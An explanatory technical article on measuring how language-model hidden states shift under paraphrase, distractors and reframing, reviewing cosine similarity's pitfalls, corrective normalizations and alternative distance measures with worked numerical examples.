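# Measuring how hidden states in language models move under paraphrase, distractors and reframing

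## What is hidden-state drift?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to predict the next piece. Rewording the prompt changes these numbers, and hidden-state drift is the size of that change. Researchers measure it because a model's answer often depends on a question's wording as well as its meaning, and they want to know what happens inside the model when the wording affects the answer.

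### How a prompt becomes hidden states

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, a network design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table learned during training.

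These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the feedforward part then transforms each position's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at a position is a running total of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. Many papers call it an activation or a representation.

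Attention lets the hidden state at position *i* draw only on positions 1 to *i*, so in the sentence "John buys four apples" the vector at "four" does not depend on "apples". Two prompts with the same opening therefore have the same hidden states at every position before the first token where they differ. Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from there. It multiplies the final-layer vector at that position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

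Even a small model produces a large amount of hidden-state data from a short prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers for the smaller of its two models. A 40-token prompt therefore produces 960 hidden states, or about 2.8 million numbers. Anyone comparing two prompts has to select a few of these vectors and summarize the difference between them in a readable form.

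### Displacement and drift

Write *h*(*x*, *ℓ*, *i*) for the hidden state that a model computes for prompt *x* after layer *ℓ* at token position *i*, and let *x*′ be the changed prompt. The displacement is the difference between the two vectors:

Δ = *h*(*x*′, *ℓ*, *i*′) − *h*(*x*, *ℓ*, *i*)

The changed prompt needs its own position, *i*′, because a reworded text seldom has the same number of tokens as the original. The displacement is itself a vector, with a direction as well as a length. Drift is a single number, the distance between the two hidden states:

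drift = *d*(*h*(*x*′, *ℓ*, *i*′), *h*(*x*, *ℓ*, *i*))

Here *d* can be any distance measure. The most common is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

A drift of 0.2 means little unless we know the pair of prompts, the token position, the layer and the distance measure. Published work differs on all of them. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, pair causal questions that have opposite answers and read the hidden state at the last prompt token. They subtract the changed prompt's hidden state from the original's, which reverses the direction of the displacement without changing its length. *TokDrift* (2025), which examines rewritten code, uses the last token of each altered stretch. *StateSwap* (2026) poses multiple-choice questions under two different instructions and appends a new marker token to every prompt. It pads the instructions to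 equal length so that the marker sits at the same position in both versions, then compares the hidden states there.

Measured drift also depends on the layer and the metric. *TokDrift* compared hidden states in Qwen-32B before and after its rewrites and found higher cosine similarity in the middle layers than at the last layer, so the same edit can count as a larger movement at the last layer. *Shadows in the Attention* (2025) tracked internal change in Llama-3 8B as relevant or irrelevant context accumulated over multiple rounds. In round 15, relevant context produced a larger change than irrelevant context on both metrics, by 7% on Cos-Drift and 29% on Ent-Drift.

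### One problem, several changes

This arithmetic problem is adapted from one in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026): "A shop sells apples at 3 dollars each and oranges at 5 dollars each. John buys four apples and two oranges. How much does he spend?" The answer is 22 dollars.

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Apples cost 3 dollars apiece and oranges 5. What is John's bill for four apples and two oranges?" | 22 dollars |
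| Distractor | The original, with "The shop also stocks seven kinds of tea" before the question | 22 dollars |
| Framing change (emotion) | The original, after "Ugh, this homework is ruining my evening!" | 22 dollars |
| Framing change (role) | The original, after "You are an accountant checking a receipt." | 22 dollars |
| Meaning-changing edit | The original, with "five apples" in place of "four apples" | 25 dollars |

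A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the meaning and the correct answer. A distractor is inserted text that gives no evidence about the answer. A framing change alters the tone, role, instruction or angle without changing the underlying problem. A meaning-changing edit alters what the prompt says or asks, often with a single word.

The paraphrase replaces or moves much of the text, while the edit in the last row, from "four" to "five", changes only one word but also changes the answer. The one-word edit should move a hidden state further than the paraphrase does if the state mainly records the problem to be solved, and less far if it mainly records the wording. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring drift under both changes.

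Some changes fit more than one category. A complaint about homework is irrelevant to the price of apples, so it fits the definitions of both a distractor and a framing change. It is also not always obvious whether a rewording has kept the meaning. Thakur and colleagues had a language model check every rewording, with the rule that "half an hour" may replace "30 minutes" but "72 hours" may not replace "8 days".

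### Why anyone measures it

The motive for measuring hidden-state drift comes from how models behave when a problem's wording changes but its answer does not. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) reported that adding a single irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem significantly lowered performance. Later models that reason at length before answering do better, but in *DAGGER* (2026) distractors still lowered their scores on maths problems by 14 to 20 percentage points. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) kept every quantity fixed but rewrote problems in emotional language, such as that of a frustrated student working out what exam mark would rescue a grade. Accuracy across eighteen models fell by 2 to 10 points. In the four model architectures they examined internally, the emotional versions moved the final-layer hidden states three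 to four times as far in cosine distance as neutral rewordings did.

*The Wording Effect*, published in August 2026 by researchers at IBM, is the broadest of these behavioural studies. It took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (questions from many subjects) and MATH-Hard. One language model generated variations of each problem, and a second discarded any variation whose correct answer had changed, leaving an average of about 20 per problem. The variations were linguistic (changing wording and style), referential (names or units), pragmatic (tone and context) or structural (the order or format of the text). Eight open-weight models then answered the originals and the variations, and a third language model marked the answers.

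Rewording problems flipped answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It got the original right but at least one variation wrong on 55.2% of the problems, and the original wrong but at least one variation right on another 5.8%. Its accuracy is therefore 38.2% if it must answer every wording of a problem correctly, and 99.2% if one correct answer is enough. Across all pairs of model and benchmark, that gap averaged 74.7 points. Thakur and colleagues call such flips "drift", but they recorded no hidden states, so "flip" is the less confusing term.

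They conclude that the strongest models' scores depend most on wording, since rephrasing makes those models lose far more correct answers than they gain. Much of this is because a model can lose only answers it had right, and stronger models have more of those. The order reverses when losses are measured as a share of each model's correct answers. On GSM8K, Phi-4 lost 59% of its correct answers to at least one variation, while the much weaker Mistral-7B lost 94%.

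The finding most relevant to hidden states is that persona framing (retelling the same problem in the world of a farmer or an artist, for example) and paragraph reordering reduce accuracy more than entity substitution, which swaps one named thing for another throughout the problem. Persona framing and reordering don't change any number or relation in the problem. The apples-and-oranges problem is a small example. Qwen3-8B answered a plain rephrasing correctly but failed when the same fruit was sold at the same prices at a farmers' market.

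Thakur and colleagues infer that the damage follows surface form, not comprehension. The inference is reasonable, but their comparison doesn't control for the size of the edit. Entity substitution leaves nearly every sentence intact, while persona framing rewrites them. In their data, variations of roughly the original length broke 19.6% of correct answers and those more than twice as long broke 34.7%, so the amount of new text may explain part of the difference. Still, the effects varied widely by transformation. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions broke 48.9% of correct answers and adding whitespace broke 11.7%, and the ranking of transformations was largely the same across the eight models.

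Language models validated the variations and marked the answers, and no human checked their work. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for those tasks, the average share of problems lost to rephrasing dropped from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The ranking of models by fragility barely changed, so the comparisons between models look more reliable than the exact rates.

Scoring methods can also make a model look sensitive to prompt wording when it barely is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring rules often reject correct answers given in an unexpected form. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 prompt templates was 0.28 under such rules and 0.005 when a language model judged the answers. This objection applies less to *The Wording Effect*, whose judge accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen"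 as the same answer. Average accuracy can also stay steady while answers to individual questions switch between right and wrong. When Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers, only 73% of questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

The strongest recent models are steadier than the ones IBM tested, which had at most 34 billion parameters. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier model families each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased moral scenarios, though ten pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated attempts and close variants.

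Flips of this kind show that wording changed the outcome, but not where in the computation it did so. The farmers' market version may lead the model to represent a different problem, starting in the early layers, or both versions may have nearly the same hidden states until near the output. Researchers compare the hidden states layer by layer, hoping to find out which happens.

### Output drift and training

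Several papers use "drift" to mean changes in the text a model writes. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, gave models paraphrased prompts, used separate sentence-embedding models to turn each response into a single vector, and measured the cosine distance between the vectors. Mean distances ran from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. The method needs only the responses, so it works on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. But the vectors come from the embedding models and represent the finished text, not the computation that produced it.

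Output drift can be large even when the substance of the answer stays the same. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) removed function names from programming prompts and added jargon step by step, and the models' written explanations moved steadily away from the first version. More than half of the explanations that moved by a cosine distance of at least 0.30 came with code that still passed the original tests.

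A hidden state can also reflect a difference between two prompts that doesn't affect the model's answer. Ding and Zhang tested models on questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, recovered the answer that the premises support at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. To investigate whether a particular displacement causes a change in the answer, researchers use activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another.

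Training also moves hidden states because it changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that define its computations. Measurements of drift under rewording keep those weights fixed, as Ding and Zhang did for every model they tested. The same model processes two prompts, so any difference between the hidden states comes from the text. Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning instead use one prompt and two sets of weights.

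## What does cosine similarity measure, and when does it mislead?

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For hidden states *u* and *v*, the formula is

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The dot product *u*·*v* multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Cosine distance therefore runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite vectors.

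For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean (straight-line) distance determine each other. Expanding ‖*u* − *v*‖² gives ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2*u*·*v*, which equals 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*) when both lengths are 1. The squared Euclidean distance is therefore twice the cosine distance, 1 − cos(*u*, *v*), so quadrupling the cosine distance doubles the Euclidean distance.

Hidden states don't have length 1, and cosine discards their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine of 1 although they lie 45 units apart. Much of the model discards length too. In Llama and similar models, every attention or feedforward part first passes its input *x* through a step called RMSNorm, for which Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, give this formula:

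*n*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ / RMS(*x*), where RMS(*x*) = √((*x*₁² + … + *x*_d²)/*d* + *ε*)

Here *d* is the number of coordinates, *w*ⱼ is a learned weight for coordinate *j*, and *ε* is a tiny constant. Doubling *x* leaves *n* practically unchanged, so the next part of the model receives the hidden state's direction but almost no information about its length.

Length matters again one step later, when the model adds the part's output to the unscaled *x*. Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns the vector by 45 degrees, but adding (0, 1) to (10, 0) turns it by less than 6. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) found in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that last-token states grow longer with depth in all three language models they examined. An update of a given size therefore changes the cosine less in a late layer than in an early one. If cosine drift levels off towards the end of a model,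 the late layers may still be adding differences between the two prompts.

### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Two hypothetical hidden states, *u* = (50, 1, 0) and *v* = (50, 0, 1), share only their large first coordinate. Their dot product is 2,500 and each has a squared length of 2,501, so their cosine is about 0.9996. Without the first coordinate, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

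Real hidden states have a similar problem. Ethayarajh (2019) found high cosines between randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, three early language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, the cosine between almost any two words was close to 1. This tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions regardless of the input is called anisotropy, and it is usually measured as the average cosine between random pairs.

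Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce this anisotropy. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so coordinate *i* contributes *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), and averaging this over many random pairs gives the coordinate's share of the anisotropy. They did this for 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four models with 768 coordinates per hidden state. In layer 11 of one of them, XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of it. They called such coordinates "rogue dimensions", though "outlier dimensions" is the more common name.

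A large coordinate that hardly varies pushes every cosine towards 1, but the other coordinates still determine which pairs are more alike. If *u* = *μ* + *a* and *v* = *μ* + *b*, where *μ* is a long shared vector and *a* and *b* are short vectors at right angles to it, the cosine distance is approximately ‖*a* − *b*‖² / (2‖*μ*‖²). The shared part therefore shrinks all distances by about the same factor and mostly preserves their order.

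A large coordinate that also varies is worse, because it also determines which pairs rank as more similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity and recomputing the cosines. After they removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. In XLNet's last layer, removing one coordinate reduced that figure to 3%. Yet setting these coordinates to zero inside either model barely changed the words it predicted. Cosine in those models therefore largely measured a few coordinates that had little influence on the output.

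### Massive activations in current models

Decoder models from Llama 2 onwards also have extreme values, but often at only a few token positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer. Llama-2-7B has at most four such values in a typical short text. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median size was around 0.2.

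The model depends on these values, though they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set all four to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set them to their average values instead, accuracy stayed at 69%. The massive activations therefore work like constants that the model stores at certain tokens.

Mao and colleagues also found massive activations in six newer models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The team traced these activations to a single coordinate at the input to one early feedforward block. In Llama-3.2-1B, a value of about 8.8 in that coordinate is enough to trigger outputs in the hundreds, even when the input is a string of random tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values in Gemma 3 that are too large for the 16-bit number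 format float16, which turns them into infinities. Anyone who saves hidden states in that format may be unable to compute their cosine similarity.

How massive activations affect a drift measurement depends on whether the comparison includes a token that has them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that different tokens with massive activations become nearly the same vector after normalization, so their cosine provides little information about the text. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all tokens, so one such token can affect the whole result. A value of 2,557 at one of 40 tokens still adds 64 to the average, about 300 times the median value in Llama-2-7B. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) describes this problem in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. While debugging, he found that almost any two words had a cosine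 of about 1.000 when the first token was included, so he left that token out of later averages.

Outlier dimensions, which take extreme values on most tokens, also persist in current models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found between 4 and 38 of them in the last layer of each of eight decoder models. Unlike the rogue dimensions of GPT-2, most of these affect the output. Setting them to zero in Qwen-14B lowered its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions made almost no difference. Two models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lost little accuracy when their outlier dimensions were zeroed.

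In most of the models, these coordinates raise the scores of very common words such as "the" and "in". A change in them can therefore affect what the model writes next, even if it has little to do with the meaning of the prompt.

### The cosine between unrelated prompts

The cosine needed to indicate similarity varies by model. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts from the WikiText dataset through three models and compared the last-token states of different prompts. The average cosine was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it changed little from layer to layer. A cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.2 is therefore typical for unrelated prompts in Pythia but only a quarter of the typical distance in Llama.

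The baseline also depends on which vectors are compared. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measures it for sentences. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) uses individual tokens from text in ten languages. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) averages the hidden states of whole computer programs.

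| Model | Vectors | Average cosine of random pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Last token, Wikipedia text | about 0.2 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Pythia-6.9B | Last token, Wikipedia text | about 0.8 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Mistral-7B | Last token, sentences | 0.47 | Parupudi |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Last token, sentences | 0.57 | Parupudi |
| Qwen3-8B | Single tokens, ten languages | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
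| CodeLlama-7B | Mean of all tokens, programs | 0.74 to 0.97, by layer | Diera and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | Mean of all tokens, sentences | 0.996 | Parupudi |

The two Mistral-7B values are very different, although both come from last-token states. The measurements may differ in model version and layer as well as in the text, so a baseline is useful only if it comes from the same set-up as the drift it is compared with.

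For mean-pooled states, the baseline rises with the length of the text. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) treats each token's hidden state as a shared vector *μ* plus random noise. Averaging over more tokens shrinks the noise and leaves *μ* as it was. For two unrelated texts of *m* and *n* tokens, the expected cosine is then approximately

1 / √((1 + *c*/*m*)(1 + *c*/*n*))

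where *c* is the squared length of a single token's noise divided by the squared length of *μ*. If *c* is 0.25, two single tokens have a cosine of 0.8 and two 20-token texts have a cosine of 0.99. The noise in neighbouring tokens is not really independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but Diera and colleagues saw a strong effect of length in practice. They compared programs in 11 programming languages with English descriptions of the same kind of task. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the average length of its programs reached 0.96 in size. A distractor makes a prompt longer, so it can change a mean-pooled cosine whatever it says.

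### Repairs

The simplest fix is centring, which subtracts the mean hidden state of a reference set of prompts before computing the cosine. If the reference mean is (50, 0, 0), the vectors *u* and *v* from the earlier example become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine falls from 0.9996 to 0. Centring affects measures that depend on the angle between two hidden states, but not the displacement between them, because the mean cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

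The mean has to come from more than the two vectors being compared. Subtracting the mean of *u* and *v* alone turns *u* into (*u* − *v*)/2 and *v* into (*v* − *u*)/2, so the cosine is −1 for any two different vectors. Small reference sets cause a milder version of this problem. If *n* vectors have equal lengths after subtracting their mean, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.25 for a set of five.

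Centring removes whatever the reference prompts have in common, on the assumption that it is irrelevant. If all of them are arithmetic problems, that includes whatever marks them as arithmetic. Centring can also remove the effect under study. If a researcher centres the original prompts on their own mean and the angry versions on theirs, any displacement that the angry tone adds equally to every prompt disappears. Diera and colleagues avoided this by subtracting one common mean from all the vectors in a comparison.

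The effect of centring depends on how a study uses the cosines. Holmström and colleagues used cosine to find each token's five nearest neighbours and scored, from 0 to 1, how well those neighbours mixed languages. Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average across 21 models, even though random pairs had cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. The shared direction had raised the cosines but left each token's nearest neighbours mostly the same.

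Subtracting a mean doesn't help when an outlier dimension varies a lot. Suppose the second vector is (70, 0, 1) and the reference mean is (60, 0, 0). The centred vectors are (−10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and their cosine is −0.99, still almost entirely because of the first coordinate. Standardizing deals with this by also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation across the reference set. With standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, the vectors become (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the cosine is −0.5.

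Timkey and van Schijndel tested these repairs against human ratings of word similarity. Standardizing was the most reliable, improving agreement with the ratings in nearly every layer of all four models. Centring alone helped little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still largely determined the results. But agreement with human ratings doesn't establish that a repaired cosine reflects what the model uses. Standardizing gives every coordinate the same spread, which shrinks the outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found to matter for prediction. It also magnifies coordinates that barely vary, including any whose small variations are noise.

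Another repair removes the top principal components, the directions along which the reference set varies most. This assumes that those directions carry no useful information, and Parupudi found that whether this holds depends on the model. He measured how well cosine's ranking of sentence pairs matched labels for similarity, paraphrase and entailment. In nine models where one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, removing the top ten directions raised the average rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions made little difference. In ten models with more evenly spread vectors, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions held useful information.

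The directions with the most variance can also lack the information a researcher is looking for. In some middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. A linear probe trained on those two could not identify a sentence's language, but probes trained on the remaining directions were right at least 96% of the time. Removing the top two would therefore have preserved the language information that keeping only those two would have lost. Neither choice is safe without checking what the directions contain.

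Whitening goes furthest, rescaling and mixing the coordinates until every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. This gives small variations as much weight as large ones, so magnified noise can hide a strong signal. Whitening also needs a lot of data, because hidden states with 4,096 coordinates have about 8.4 million variances and covariances to estimate. A set of 500 reference prompts is too small for this, and whitening the hidden states of those same prompts will normally give every pair a cosine of exactly −1/499, regardless of the prompts' content.

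### Can the cosine be arbitrary?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a different objection. According to Parupudi's summary, it argues that in some linear models the cosine between learned vectors can be arbitrary. For example, a film recommender might predict each rating as the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector. Multiplying the first coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every film vector by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But two users at (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, move to (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. If both versions fit the training objective equally well, neither cosine is more correct.

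The argument doesn't carry over directly to the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm. RMSNorm adds up the squares of all the coordinates, so stretching one changes the scale of all the others, and the rest of the network cannot simply undo the change. The weights can undo a rotation of the whole residual stream, but rotations don't change cosines. Rotations do change the individual coordinates, so cosines computed after standardizing each coordinate can change, while those computed after centring, removing top directions or whitening stay the same.

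The objection does apply to vectors taken just after RMSNorm, which multiplies each coordinate *j* by a learned weight *w*ⱼ before the next weight matrix multiplies it again. Making *w*ⱼ ten times larger and the matching column of the matrix ten times smaller leaves the model's output the same but changes the cosine between the normalized vectors. This matters most at the last layer, because hidden states extracted there often already include the model's final normalization. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because the normalization alters it so drastically. Standardizing each coordinate cancels this rescaling, since the coordinate's standard deviation changes by the same factor.

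## Which other distances are used, and do they agree?

Doubling the length of one hidden state doesn't change its cosine with another, but adding the same vector to both usually does. Other measures treat these changes differently. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about hidden states has to specify which changes count as differences and which are only changes of coordinates. Researchers make that decision when they choose a measure, often without stating it.

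Most drift measures compare two vectors, such as the last-token states of a prompt and its paraphrase. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance instead compare two sets of vectors, such as the states for 500 prompts and those for their 500 paraphrases. Each produces a single number for how closely the arrangement of states in one set matches the arrangement in the other, but doesn't measure how far any individual state moved.

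### Euclidean distance

Euclidean distance is the length of the displacement, ‖*h*′ − *h*‖. A large component that both hidden states share cancels in the subtraction, so it cannot hide a difference as it does with cosine. But the distance depends on how long the vectors are:

‖*u* − *v*‖² = (‖*u*‖ − ‖*v*‖)² + 2‖*u*‖‖*v*‖(1 − cos(*u*, *v*))

The squared Euclidean distance between two states is the squared difference in their lengths plus the cosine distance multiplied by twice the product of their lengths. At a cosine distance of 0.1, two states of length 10 are about 4.5 apart, and two states of length 100 are about 45 apart.

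Hidden-state vectors grow longer with depth, so Euclidean drift tends to rise from layer to layer even when the angle between them stays the same. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, listed for ICML 2026, reports that raw Euclidean distances between prompts generally increased with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens, mainly because the vectors grew longer. Differences between topics became visible under centred cosine distance. Rising Euclidean drift is therefore weak evidence that later layers amplify a change in wording.

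Relative Euclidean distance, ‖*h*′ − *h*‖ / ‖*h*‖, doesn't change when both states grow by the same factor. If the two states have the same length, it equals the square root of twice the cosine distance, so it adds information only when the lengths differ. It also brings back the problem of shared components. The vectors (50, 1, 0) and (50, 0, 1) are 1.41 apart, but their relative distance is 0.03. Dividing the Euclidean distance by the average distance between unrelated prompts at the same layer avoids this, because the shared component cancels from both distances.

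### Rank and L1 measures

Euclidean distance squares the difference in each coordinate, so one outlier dimension can dominate it. If one coordinate changes by 20 and a hundred others change by 1 each, the large change makes up 80% of the squared Euclidean distance (400 of 500). It makes up only 17% of the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences (20 of 120).

Canberra distance divides each absolute difference by |*u*ᵢ| + |*v*ᵢ|, so no coordinate can contribute more than 1. Rank correlation ranks the coordinates within each vector and correlates the two lists of ranks, so only the order of their values matters. For (50, 1, 0) and (50, 0, 1), the ranks are (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), which have a correlation of 0.5, while the cosine is 0.9996.

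Parupudi also tested 18 alternatives to cosine on his labelled sentence pairs. In the nine models with a dominant coordinate, the rank measure's correlation with the labels was on average 0.053 higher than cosine's. The improvement was 0.051 for Canberra distance and 0.028 for L1 distance, while Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine. In the ten models with more evenly spread variance, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001.

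The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted these gains well (rank correlation 0.86 across the models), but model size did not. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067, while SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a model of the same size trained to compare texts, gained 0.004. Removing the top ten principal components erased 87% of the alternatives' advantage in the nine models. Rank and L1 measures therefore mostly compensate for the same dominant directions that the repairs to cosine remove.

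When cosine does badly on a comparison, the other distances do little better. The PAWS dataset contains sentence pairs made by scrambling words, so two sentences can have nearly the same words but different meanings. Across the nine models, cosine's correlation with the PAWS paraphrase labels averaged 0.14, and the best alternative raised that by 0.03.

A rotation of the residual stream that the model's weights undo can change rank and L1 measures, but it doesn't change cosine. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises its L1 length from 1 to 1.41.

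### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance compares a displacement Δ with the ordinary variation among hidden states. If Σ is the covariance matrix of a reference set of prompts, the distance is

*d*_M = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)

Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance between vectors after whitening. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this is the Euclidean distance between the standardized vectors. The distance stays the same under any invertible linear transformation that also applies to the reference set. It is suited to testing whether a rewording moved the hidden state in an unusual way.

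When there are fewer reference prompts than coordinates, Σ has no inverse. The standard substitute is the pseudo-inverse, but like whitening, it normally puts every pair of reference prompts at the same distance. Yao and colleagues cite a more general result by Kornblith and colleagues. If the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, a similarity measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish one full-rank set of vectors from another.

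### The causal inner product

The model's last step gives another way to decide which directions matter. The score for token *y* is the dot product *h*·*γ*(*y*), where *h* is the final hidden state after normalization and *γ*(*y*) is the token's unembedding vector, its row in the output matrix. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a transformation that multiplies every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every hidden state by the inverse transpose of *A*. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the distances between hidden states, so the outputs alone cannot determine which distances are right, as with the film recommender's vectors.

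*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a "causal inner product". An inner product is a rule that fixes lengths and angles, and this one puts two concepts at right angles if each can vary without the other, as a word's language and its gender can.

Their concrete version uses Σ_γ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. For two unembedding vectors, the inner product is *γ*ᵀ Σ_γ⁻¹ *γ*′, which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) shows to be the ordinary dot product after whitening. Hidden states transform in the opposite way, so the distance between them uses Σ_γ itself and not its inverse:

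*d*_C = √(Δᵀ Σ_γ Δ)

A displacement Δ changes the score of token *y* by Δ·*γ*(*y*), and Δᵀ Σ_γ Δ is the variance of those changes over the vocabulary. The causal distance is their standard deviation. If a displacement raises half of the scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, its causal distance is 1. If it raises every score by 5, its causal distance is 0, and the probabilities stay the same. Using the inverse covariance by mistake would magnify the directions that affect the scores least.

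The interpretation holds only at the end of the model, because later layers still transform a displacement in a middle layer. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also found that the right angles reported as evidence about concepts appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Yao and colleagues cite a similar argument that high-dimensional vectors are often nearly at right angles anyway and that whitening can add to the effect. These objections weaken the case that the geometry reveals how a model organizes concepts, but the algebra still justifies using *d*_C to measure changes in the scores.

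### Divergence between next-token distributions

The causal distance gives every token equal weight, including the many thousands that the model would almost never choose. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities directly:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

Here *p* is the next-token distribution after the original prompt, *q* is the one after the changed prompt, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For a small displacement of the final hidden state, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the changes in token scores, with each token weighted by its probability. If the model puts 99.9% of its probability on one token, a displacement that mostly changes the scores of the other tokens can have a large causal distance but almost no KL divergence.

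The more likely answer can change when the divergence is small and stay the same when it is large. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". If the probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 49%, KL divergence is only 0.0008 (using natural logarithms), but the more likely answer changes. If "yes" falls from 99% to 60%, the divergence is 0.46 and the more likely answer is still "yes". The measure also covers only one token, so it can miss the difference between two prompts that both make "The" almost certain as the first word but then lead to different answers. It also misses differences that stay inside the model, such as the correct answers that Ding and Zhang's probes recovered when the output was wrong.

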